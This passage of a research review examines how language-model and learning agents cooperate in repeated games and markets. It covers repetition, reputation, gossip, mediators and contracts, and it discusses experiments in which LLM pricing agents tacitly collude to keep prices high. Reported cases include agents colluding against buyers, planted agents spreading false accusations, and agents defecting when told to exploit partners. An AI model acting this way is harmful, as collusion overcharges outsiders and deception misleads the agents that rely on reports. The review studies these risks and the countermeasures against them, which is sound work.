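If models cooperated because they could not reason, they should cooperate less as they improve. Some evidence suggests that they do. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, become free-riders in public goods games. Liu and colleagues cite it, along with Li and Shirado (2025), as evidence that reasoning models can cooperate less than other models.

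Affonso's results show no such general trend. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. Across successive generations of small OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

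Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the smaller Haiku models. Affonso takes this as a sign that cooperation may grow with capability. But part of the gap may come from the opponents. The larger models faced only fixed strategies, while the Haiku models also played other language models, including several that almost always defected.

Another experiment removed the conflict of interest. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had groups of ten agents exchange information they needed for their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and all had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 still completed only 17% as many tasks as a perfect group would have, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%.

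To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of each exchange at a time. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the perfect score, so it could ask for what it needed and finish its tasks. When software made all the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. They conclude that o3 could do the work but withheld information.

The same method gives a less clear result for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software took over the requests, although it had answered about 95% of requests without this change. The automated requests may have disrupted its work, so the low score may not measure willingness alone.

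Across the eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The experiment therefore shows that a more capable model can cooperate less, but not whether capability usually helps or hurts cooperation. It also can't show how such models would act in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agent gains by withholding help.

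### Unable to count or unwilling to defect

Neyman's theorem, Theorem 4 and Halpern and Pass's result on penalties for memory use would be more applicable to present agents if those agents could not count rounds. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models defected once they could identify the last round. Their prompts made that round easy to identify, so the tests did not show whether these models could have kept count unaided over hundreds of rounds.

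A model's limits hardly matter for most deployed agents, because the owner can work around them. The owner can give the agent a file for notes, or wrap the model in a short program that counts the rounds and overrides its choice in the last one. The theorems could still apply on a platform that runs all the agents itself and controls what they can store.

An unwillingness to defect would not make any of those theorems apply, but it would support the theory of Kreps and his co-authors, in which selfish players cooperate because their partner might be committed to cooperation. Some current models behave much like such partners. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and 1% of a selfish agent's partners are committed to grim trigger while the rest always defect. Grim trigger is then worthwhile for the agent only if at least 52 rounds remain, but if a quarter of its partners are committed, four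 rounds are enough. Models that are reluctant to defect can therefore give selfish agents a reason to cooperate for most of a short game. They would also help opt-for-tat, which needs a steady supply of cooperative partners.

This reluctance is easy to remove, though. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt for a game with no stated end, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defected almost always, while Llama 3.3 70B still played grim trigger. A self-interested owner might well write that sentence. When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five models switched to permanent defection, although GPT-5 and Llama sometimes cooperated in the first round.

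A new version of a model may also behave differently from the previous one. All the models in these tests came out before mid-2026, so the results are a poor guide to newer models.

### A test that would separate the two

An experiment could separate the two explanations by having a model play a long game of known length against grim trigger. In half of the games, the prompt would show the current round number. In the other half, the model would see only its partner's last move and whatever notes it had kept itself. Every prompt would tell the model to maximise its own points, so that it had a clear reason to defect at the end. The results would mean different things:

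| Last round, number shown | Last round, number hidden | What limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| defects | cooperates | it cannot keep count, as the theorems assume |
| defects | defects | neither limit protects cooperation |
| cooperates | cooperates | it is unwilling to defect or does not see that defection pays |

Researchers could interpret the third result by asking the model afterwards which round it had just played and which move would have earned the most. If it answered both correctly, it was unwilling to defect. They should also repeat the games without the instruction to maximise points, to measure how much of the cooperation depends on the owner's wording. Finally, they should check every answer for the cut-offs that affected Pechon-Elkins and Chun's first results.

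Each condition would need about 300 games, because if none had a last-round defection, we could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. Affonso paid about 15 cents per trial for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly for ten-round games. At that price, four conditions of 300 games would cost about $180. Games of 100 rounds would cost well over ten times as much if the model kept notes that grew as it played, but they would test its ability to count much better than ten-round games.

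## Do agents settle on the cooperative equilibrium?

Agents can defect from the first round onward even if they ignore the last round. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts, so a designer who has made cooperation an equilibrium still has to find out whether agents will reach it.

The same two agents can sustain cooperation in some matches and never reach it in others. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the moves from ten matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between the language models Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, and δ was 0.8, well above the 1/3 needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. Gemini cooperated in the first round of every match. DeepSeek did so in five, and in those matches both models cooperated to the end. In the other five, DeepSeek defected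 in the first round, and the two models never cooperated in the same round.

The starting point also matters in large populations. Suppose owners choose between grim trigger and permanent defection in a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.8. If a share p of the population uses grim trigger, a grim-trigger agent earns an average of 4 + 6p points per game and a permanent defector earns 5 + 2p, so grim trigger earns more only if p is above 1/4. If owners gradually switch to whichever program earns more, a population that starts with 30% grim trigger ends up cooperating, while one that starts with 20% ends up defecting.

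Mediators can lead agents to cooperate even from a worse starting point, because delegating never earns less than defecting and earns more on average as soon as anyone else delegates. The same is true of accepting a fair contract.

### Learners that ignore one another

Many learning agents try different moves and repeat the ones that led to high payoffs, without reasoning about equilibria. An independent learner does this using only its own payoffs and treats the other agents as part of its environment.

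Defection is dominant in a single exchange of packets, so two agents learning by trial and error both learn to defect. Each then earns less because its partner defects too, but defecting still looks better than cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues cite 1996 work by Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites as early evidence that independent learners tend towards defection in single-round dilemmas. Anastassacos and colleagues saw the same tendency when they matched learners at random.

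A learner with no memory can't benefit from repetition, because its moves cannot depend on what its partner did. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) report in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that earlier work found no equilibrium in which memoryless learners prefer cooperation. They prove that learners that remember one round can learn to cooperate under certain conditions.

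### When Q-learners come to cooperate

The proof concerns Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. The agent keeps a table that estimates the value of each move in each situation. An agent that remembers one round can face four situations, because each player either cooperated or defected, so its table has eight entries. It usually makes the move with the higher value, but sometimes explores by making the other one. After each round, it updates the entry for the move it made:

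new value = old value + α × (payoff + δ × best value in the new situation − old value).

The step size α controls how much a single round changes the estimate.

Bertrand and colleagues study self-play, in which both agents choose their moves from the same table. Three strategies are then stable: permanent defection, grim trigger, and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and otherwise defects. Pavlov is stable if exploration is rare and

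δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

This threshold is 1/2 for the packets. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, or 3, 2, 1 and 0, it is 1, so no δ is high enough. Against Pavlov, a permanent defector alternates between earning T and P, which averages the same as cooperating with those payoffs. Bertrand and colleagues later restate the condition with T − P as the numerator. This appears to be a mistake, since it would put the threshold above 1 in every prisoner's dilemma.

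The packet game shows how two agents can move from permanent defection to Pavlov. Suppose δ is 0.8, the agents never explore, and their table starts with these invented values:

| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| both defected | −2 | −1 |
| both cooperated | 1 | 2 |

Defecting also starts with a higher value than cooperating after rounds in which only one agent cooperated. Both agents therefore begin by defecting and lose $1 a round. The value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards −5, the value of losing $1 every round. When this value drops below −2, both agents try cooperating and earn $1 each.

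That puts them in the second row, where they defect again. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls. Once it drops below 1, they cooperate in that state too. The value of doing so rises towards 5, and they cooperate in every round from then on.

The agents need optimistic starting values. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection began below −5, they would never try it. If the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation began below about −0.56, they would alternate forever and earn nothing on average. The theorem requires that:

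- both agents use the same table and remember one round
- they start by defecting, after a round in which both defected
- the starting values for cooperation are optimistic, within certain limits
- δ is above Pavlov's threshold
- the step size and the exploration rate are small.

If the agents explore, the theorem guarantees only that, with high probability, they reach either Pavlov or the alternating pattern. Bertrand and colleagues count both as cooperative, although agents earn nothing from the alternating pattern in the packet game. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, agents cooperated more often when they took small steps and explored little. They never learned to cooperate when the exploration rate was 20%.

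The shared table makes cooperation much easier. Without exploration, two agents that start after mutual defection and use the same table always make the same move, so neither ever receives the temptation payoff T for defecting on a cooperator. The retaliation that deters defection under Pavlov is left over from their starting values, and the agents never test it. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the main limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations from 2023 in which learners with separate tables still cooperated most of the time, but their proof doesn't cover that case.

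An agent designer can influence the starting values through early training. Bertrand and colleagues first trained a neural-network version of the learner against a partner that moved at random, then had it play against itself, and it learned Pavlov. A random partner cooperates half the time, so the learner finds that defecting yields more than cooperating but also comes to expect fairly high payoffs.

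### Six language models under four mechanisms

A system designer has no such control over language models, which arrive with habits from their earlier training. Tewolde and colleagues tested how well repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts lead them to cooperate. The six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning. The prompts told every agent to maximise its own total points. They played four games:

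| Game | How an agent cooperates | Payoff if all defect | Payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| prisoner's dilemma | gives up 1 point so that its partner gains 2 | 1 | 2 |
| public goods, three players | gives up 1 point, which becomes 1.5 points shared among all three | 1 | 1.5 |
| traveller's dilemma | names a price of 5, although the agent with the lower price takes 2 points from the other | 2 | 5 |
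| trust game | invests, or shares the returns on the other's investment | 4 | 10 |

Under repetition and reputation, the researchers showed agents the last three rounds and told them each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. They ran 15 rounds each time and gave later rounds less weight to match those odds. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round. One version showed them their partner's recent rounds, and a fuller version also showed the rounds of that partner's past partners, and so on. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed one and the group voted on which to use. Every combination of models played three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions in total.

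The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. The single-game columns show the published averages converted to this scale. "After selection" gives the result of replicator dynamics, which the researchers did not run for reputation because agents had no fixed partners.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
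|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often. Repetition produced the highest payoffs in the trust game and did nearly as well as mediators in the prisoner's dilemma, but it was much weaker in the other two games. In those two games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round. In the public goods game, an agent also can't punish one free-rider without hurting the third player.

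Contracts did best overall, partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other agents did. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The winning proposal also gives the agents a common plan, whereas in repeated games they have to find one as they play.

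### Why reputation did worst

Tewolde and colleagues proved that reputation can sustain cooperation as well as the other mechanisms can, so its poor results surprised them. An experiment with people had also suggested that reputation would do better, although it used a different game.

The models gave each other little reason to earn a good record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini agents defected at least half the time, which left many with bad records from the start.

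A simple model shows how early defections can spread when partners change. Suppose 10% of a large population defects in the first round, and every agent then defects on any partner whose visible record contains a defection. If records show only the last round, the share of defectors stays at 10%. If they show the last three rounds, it reaches 34% in round four and 92% in round seven, because each punishment goes on the punisher's record and provokes more defections. This may be why shorter records led to somewhat more cooperation when Tewolde and colleagues varied their length.

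Fuller records are supposed to prevent this by showing which defections were justified. But the standing norm, which Tewolde and colleagues use in their proof, requires the complete history, and the agents saw only three rounds. The agents also had to judge for themselves who had deserved cooperation or defection, and the longer record showed them more defections.

The evidence that more information hurts is weaker than the averages suggest. About two-thirds of the gap between the two versions of reputation comes from the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma with five combinations of record length and δ, and fuller records did better in two of them.

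Reputation did work in a stag hunt, where each agent prefers to cooperate if it expects its partner to, but risks a low payoff if its partner doesn't. Agents averaged 3.7 points without a mechanism and almost 5, the payoff for mutual cooperation, under either form of reputation. Contracts raised the average only to 4.3. The models could therefore use records to coordinate, but had trouble using them to deter defection.

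### Why selection for payoff raised cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users moved to the models that earned more. They started with equal shares of the six models and ran replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o lost points by cooperating with defectors and became rare, and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

With a mechanism in place, selection instead worked against the uncooperative models. Under mediators, GPT-4o averaged 0.24, while both Gemini agents averaged at least 0.85, largely because GPT-4o often failed to delegate. It sometimes wrote that delegating was the dominant choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". As such models became rarer, those that remained met more cooperative partners and reached nearly full cooperation.

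Selection also reduced exploitation. With contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation pays. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude could be too generous under contracts, and that this mattered less once the models that sometimes defected became rare.

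These results depend on the choice of models and on their equal starting shares. A population of mostly permanent defectors could stay that way, as in the example with 20% grim trigger. Owners also couldn't introduce new agents designed to exploit the others in the simulation. All six agents used models from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently. Each pairing had only three repetitions, so Tewolde and colleagues rely on the aggregate results rather than individual match-ups.

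### Reputation through gossip

Reputation worked much better when agents could judge one another. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) randomly paired agents as donor and recipient. The donor could give up c points to give the recipient a larger amount, b. The two agents then swapped roles and moved on to new partners, and no pair met twice. After each exchange, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, some approving and some critical.

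A donor that gives loses c now and can expect to receive b in the next round. If the others help only agents that have never refused, giving is worthwhile when δ is at least c/b. For the packets, the threshold is 1/3. As usual, it is also an equilibrium for every agent to refuse.

Zhu and colleagues set δ at 0.99 and ran each of eight models five times. The table shows how often donors gave:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
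|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The lower averages partly reflect which equilibrium each run reached. For Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, results varied between runs almost as much as those averages allow, so some runs must have ended close to full cooperation and others close to full defection.

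Agents also need to agree on what a report means. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents were told which number was good. Even then, several models did worse than with open messages. In a written message, an agent can explain whether a defection was justified, which readers of a bare record have to work out themselves.

The system also withstood some lying. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and made false accusations. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, because they checked reports against their own experience.

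The contrast with Tewolde and colleagues' results doesn't show that gossip works better than a record of moves, because the gossip study used a higher δ and a different game, and each of its communities ran on a single model. Without gossip, its agents knew nothing about strangers, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. A fairer comparison would test gossip and records on the same mixed population of models.

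### Why models defect once and cooperate repeatedly

Models that defect in single rounds often cooperate in repeated games mainly because their incentives change when the same partner will probably return. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, the same six agents averaged 0.10 in a single round and 0.77 when the game was repeated. Even when they cooperated, the agents most often cited their own payoffs and equilibrium play as reasons. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, reasoning models also mostly refused to give when the game had a known end, even with gossip.

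Incentives don't fully explain why agents cooperate. Some of the chat models in the gossip study gave even when they could expect nothing in return, and the Claude models in Affonso's tests often cooperated in a round they knew was the last.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When Pal and colleagues told five models to maximise their points in a game with no stated end, three almost always defected. Tewolde and colleagues gave models a similar instruction, but also told them the chance of another round and warned them that partners would see each move and might respond to it. The two studies used different models, so comparing them can't show how much the warning mattered. A platform could easily test its effect by including it in only some prompts.

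### How long the game should last

Language models don't always cooperate more when δ is higher, even though a higher δ should make cooperation easier to sustain. Yue and colleagues tested six values of δ from 0.70 to 0.95, all well above the grim-trigger threshold of 1/3. For most models, the average payoff peaked near δ = 0.925, where games last about 13 rounds on average, and cooperation was also close to its highest. Even longer games helped some models and hurt others.

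The effect of δ varied across the other tests. In the gossip study, cooperation generally rose with δ, especially among reasoning models. In the prisoner's dilemma tests by Tewolde and colleagues, raising δ from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference under repetition, but under the simpler form of reputation the average payoff fell from 0.54 to 0.32, the opposite of what theory predicts.

Cooperation may be less common in longer games because it has more chances to break down. Suppose each round carries a 2% chance that an unprovoked defection ends cooperation for good. Agents then cooperate in about 94% of rounds when δ is 0.70, but in 71% when it is 0.95. In the ten matches between Gemini and DeepSeek, cooperation never recovered from a first-round defection. A designer who wants long relationships therefore needs agents that can resume cooperating after a defection, such as those using generous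 tit-for-tat.

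## When cooperation among agents harms others

In the packet exchange, cooperation helps both owners and hurts nobody else. In other prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation between the players harms people outside the game. For example, two competing sellers can each gain by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does than if both do. They cooperate by keeping prices high, so their customers pay more. Economists call this collusion, and sellers that do it form a cartel.

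*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion, along with miscoordination and conflict, as a way that groups of AI agents can go wrong. Unlike the other two, which are failures to cooperate, collusion is cooperation that should not happen, so a system designer who measures only how often agents cooperate would count a cartel as a success.

### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

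Many experiments on pricing agents use the same simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make, and there are 100 possible buyers. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller sells

100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option to buy nothing. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives two benchmark prices from this formula. In a single round, the equilibrium is for both sellers to charge about $1.47, the competitive price. A company that owned both products would charge about $1.92, the monopoly price.

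The table shows what happens at these two prices. The buyers' gain is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Prices | Seller A earns | Seller B earns | Buyers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both charge $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 | $71.5 | $116.1 |
| A charges $1.47, B charges $1.92 | $36.8 | $11.8 | $59.0 | $107.6 |
| both charge $1.92 | $33.8 | $33.8 | $32.7 | $100.2 |

The sellers' payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, they gain about $23 between them and the buyers lose about $39. The other $16 is lost because the number of buyers who make a purchase falls from 94 to 73.

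If a seller can choose any price, its best reply to a rival charging $1.92 is to charge about $1.66, earning $41.2. Grim trigger can still sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least 0.39. Sellers that change their prices every day expect to compete again many times, so they easily satisfy this condition.

Tewolde and colleagues' theorem for repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts also applies here, because both sellers prefer the monopoly price and the buyers are not players in the game.

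### Pricing agents that keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn to collude without being instructed to. The programs were Q-learners, which learn by trial and error and can also come to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They set prices in 1,000 sessions per experiment, with no way to communicate and no initial knowledge of the market. They typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the old price.

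Learning usually took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would be impractical for most real sellers. The result also depends on the learning method. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of seven standard learning algorithms in a market where all buyers go to the cheapest seller. Of the 21 pairings that didn't include an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds. Two copies of UCB kept prices close to the maximum.

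Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. One version added that they should not undermine profitability, while another added that undercutting usually increases sales. In 21 runs with each version, average prices ended above the competitive level. They were higher with the first version, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price.

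Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, but 221 of those leaned towards avoiding one. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars and reran the same round. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average.

There is less evidence that the agents enforced high prices by punishing each other. With the first prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 1 cent on average in the round after its rival cut its price by 10 cents. That response is too small to make undercutting unprofitable. When agents with different prompts competed, the one with the second prompt charged less and earned more. High prices may therefore have come more from the agents' caution than from an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues reserve "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, but buyers pay the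 higher price with or without them.

Newer models also keep prices high. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the average price was $1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Agents can also collude without agreeing on a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), sellers chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the market between them.

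All these results come from simulations. In a study of real German petrol stations, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors used them.

### Using the designer's devices in reverse

A system designer who wants sellers to compete can reverse the mechanisms that support cooperation. Keppo, Li and colleagues tested several of these changes in the same market in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). Their agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. Two agents told to use a δ of 0.95 settled at $1.80, 22% above the competitive price.

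**Shorter relationships.** To push δ below 0.39, a designer would have to end the average relationship after fewer than two price changes. The experiments instead varied how much the prompts told agents to value the future. When Keppo and colleagues told both agents to care only about the current round, the agents charged the competitive price. When only one agent had this instruction, prices settled 10% above the competitive price. Fish and colleagues gave agents a milder instruction to prefer earlier profits, and the average price barely changed, from $1.689 to $1.685.

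A seller that profits from high prices has no reason to give its agent either instruction. Actually shortening the relationship would also damage desirable cooperation. The packet exchange needs a δ of at least 1/3, and a limit short enough to break up the cartel would leave the exchange close to failure.

**Less visible prices.** A seller that cannot see its rival's prices may not notice that the rival has undercut it. Keppo and colleagues show that if the rival notices a price cut with probability ρ, collusion requires

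δ ≥ (T − R)/[T − R + ρ(R − P)].

With the payoffs above, including $41.2 for the best price cut, and a δ of 0.95, collusion can survive if ρ is at least about 3%. Hiding prices may not reduce ρ below that, because a seller can still see in its own accounts that its sales have fallen after a rival's price cut. If one seller cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.66, the other's sales fall from about 36 units to 22.

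In the experiment, hiding the rival's past prices from one of the two agents lowered the average price to $1.58, 7% above the competitive level. This worked less well with two GPT-5-mini agents, which charged $2.31 when both saw past prices and $2.09 when only one did, still above the monopoly level. At $2.31, each seller earns only about $1.60 more than it would by competing, but the buyers' gain falls from $71.5 to $11.3.

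Bichler and colleagues found a larger difference between two set-ups for pricing agents. Agents that saw all past prices and chose one price each round could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and chose a range of prices to use over the next 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. Because the set-ups differed in several ways, the result doesn't isolate the effect of hiding prices. In a mixed pairing, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices still learned to slightly undercut a rival that kept its price high.

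Buyers need to see prices, so competitors can usually see them too. Rules can restrict private data more easily than prices, and the US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, which sells software for setting rents, restricts such data. Hiding agents' past moves in every kind of exchange would also prevent them from reciprocating, and desirable cooperation depends on reciprocity.

**More entrants.** Keppo and colleagues found that three agents charged even more than two, while four or five charged less. They measured every price against the competitive price for two sellers, which makes five sellers look nearly competitive, at 3% above it. But competition between more sellers should produce a lower price. The demand formula gives these benchmarks:

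| Sellers | Price the agents reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Distance from competitive to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 26% |

The price reached the full monopoly level with three agents and was still well above the competitive level with five. The five-agent price is the average of the lowest prices in the final round, because those agents never settled on a common price.

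A platform could also run a competing seller itself, just as it might run house agents to support cooperation. Garra added a seller that chose random prices around $1.47. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that had averaged $1.73 then charged $1.33, slightly below the new competitive price of $1.38. Adding a seller does little harm to desirable cooperation if the platform does this only in markets, but adding members to a group that shares a task can make free-riders harder to punish.

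An enforceable contract between sellers can make a cartel much more stable. If sellers can charge only $1.47 or $1.92, a contract that makes a lone undercutter pay its rival $11 makes the high price dominant. A designer can refuse to enforce such contracts, but that alone won't prevent collusion, because the agents in these experiments kept prices high without contracts. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 test by Andon Labs in which agents that could communicate used that ability to collude. Refusing to enforce any contracts would also remove the mechanism that produced the most cooperation in the tests by Tewolde and colleagues.

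A designer can also penalise the harm without penalising cooperation itself. When prices stayed above the competitive level, Garra reduced sellers' profits by an amount that grew with the accumulated overcharge. The average price fell from $1.73 to $1.51, while a warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced it only to $1.58. Each condition had just seven runs, so these results are tentative. The penalty doesn't affect packet exchanges or other useful cooperation, but whoever sets it has to estimate the competitive price.

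Instructions can have more effect than Garra's warning suggests. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, close to the cost of production. But the agents' owners may have no reason to give that instruction, and a regulator would struggle to check whether they had.

### Whether agents should cooperate in general

Researchers in cooperative AI want agents that can cooperate in many situations. Tewolde and colleagues point to how important cooperation has been in human civilisation, and treat a lack of it among AI agents as a safety problem. On this view, making agents worse at cooperating would give up the gains from packet exchanges and shared projects to prevent harm in a smaller set of cases. People can form cartels too, and the law punishes the cartel without trying to make people less cooperative.

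The opposing view is that designers should allow agents to cooperate only under rules that count the interests of outsiders. A cheated partner can retaliate or leave, but a buyer facing a cartel may have no other seller to turn to. Existing law may not help. Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy usually targets explicit agreements, and pricing agents can keep prices high without one. The agents' owners may not intend any harm or even know about it.

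One way to take outsiders' interests into account is to build agents that care about them. In the pricing example, two sellers would prefer the competitive price to the monopoly price if they valued each dollar of the buyers' gain at more than 59 cents. But they would still benefit from jointly raising the price slightly above the competitive level unless they valued each dollar of the buyers' gain at more than about 89 cents. As with agents built to care about their partners, the system designer would have to use charges or penalties to give owners a reason to build such agents.

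The disagreement depends partly on whether anyone can detect the harm in time. If a platform can measure overcharging and make sellers pay for it, the platform can let agents keep a general ability to cooperate. If outsiders are hard to identify, or the harm is hard to reverse, penalties come too late and the platform needs to set limits in advance. Those limits can depend on the agents' roles. For example, a platform could enforce contracts between a buyer and a seller but not price agreements between two sellers in the same market.
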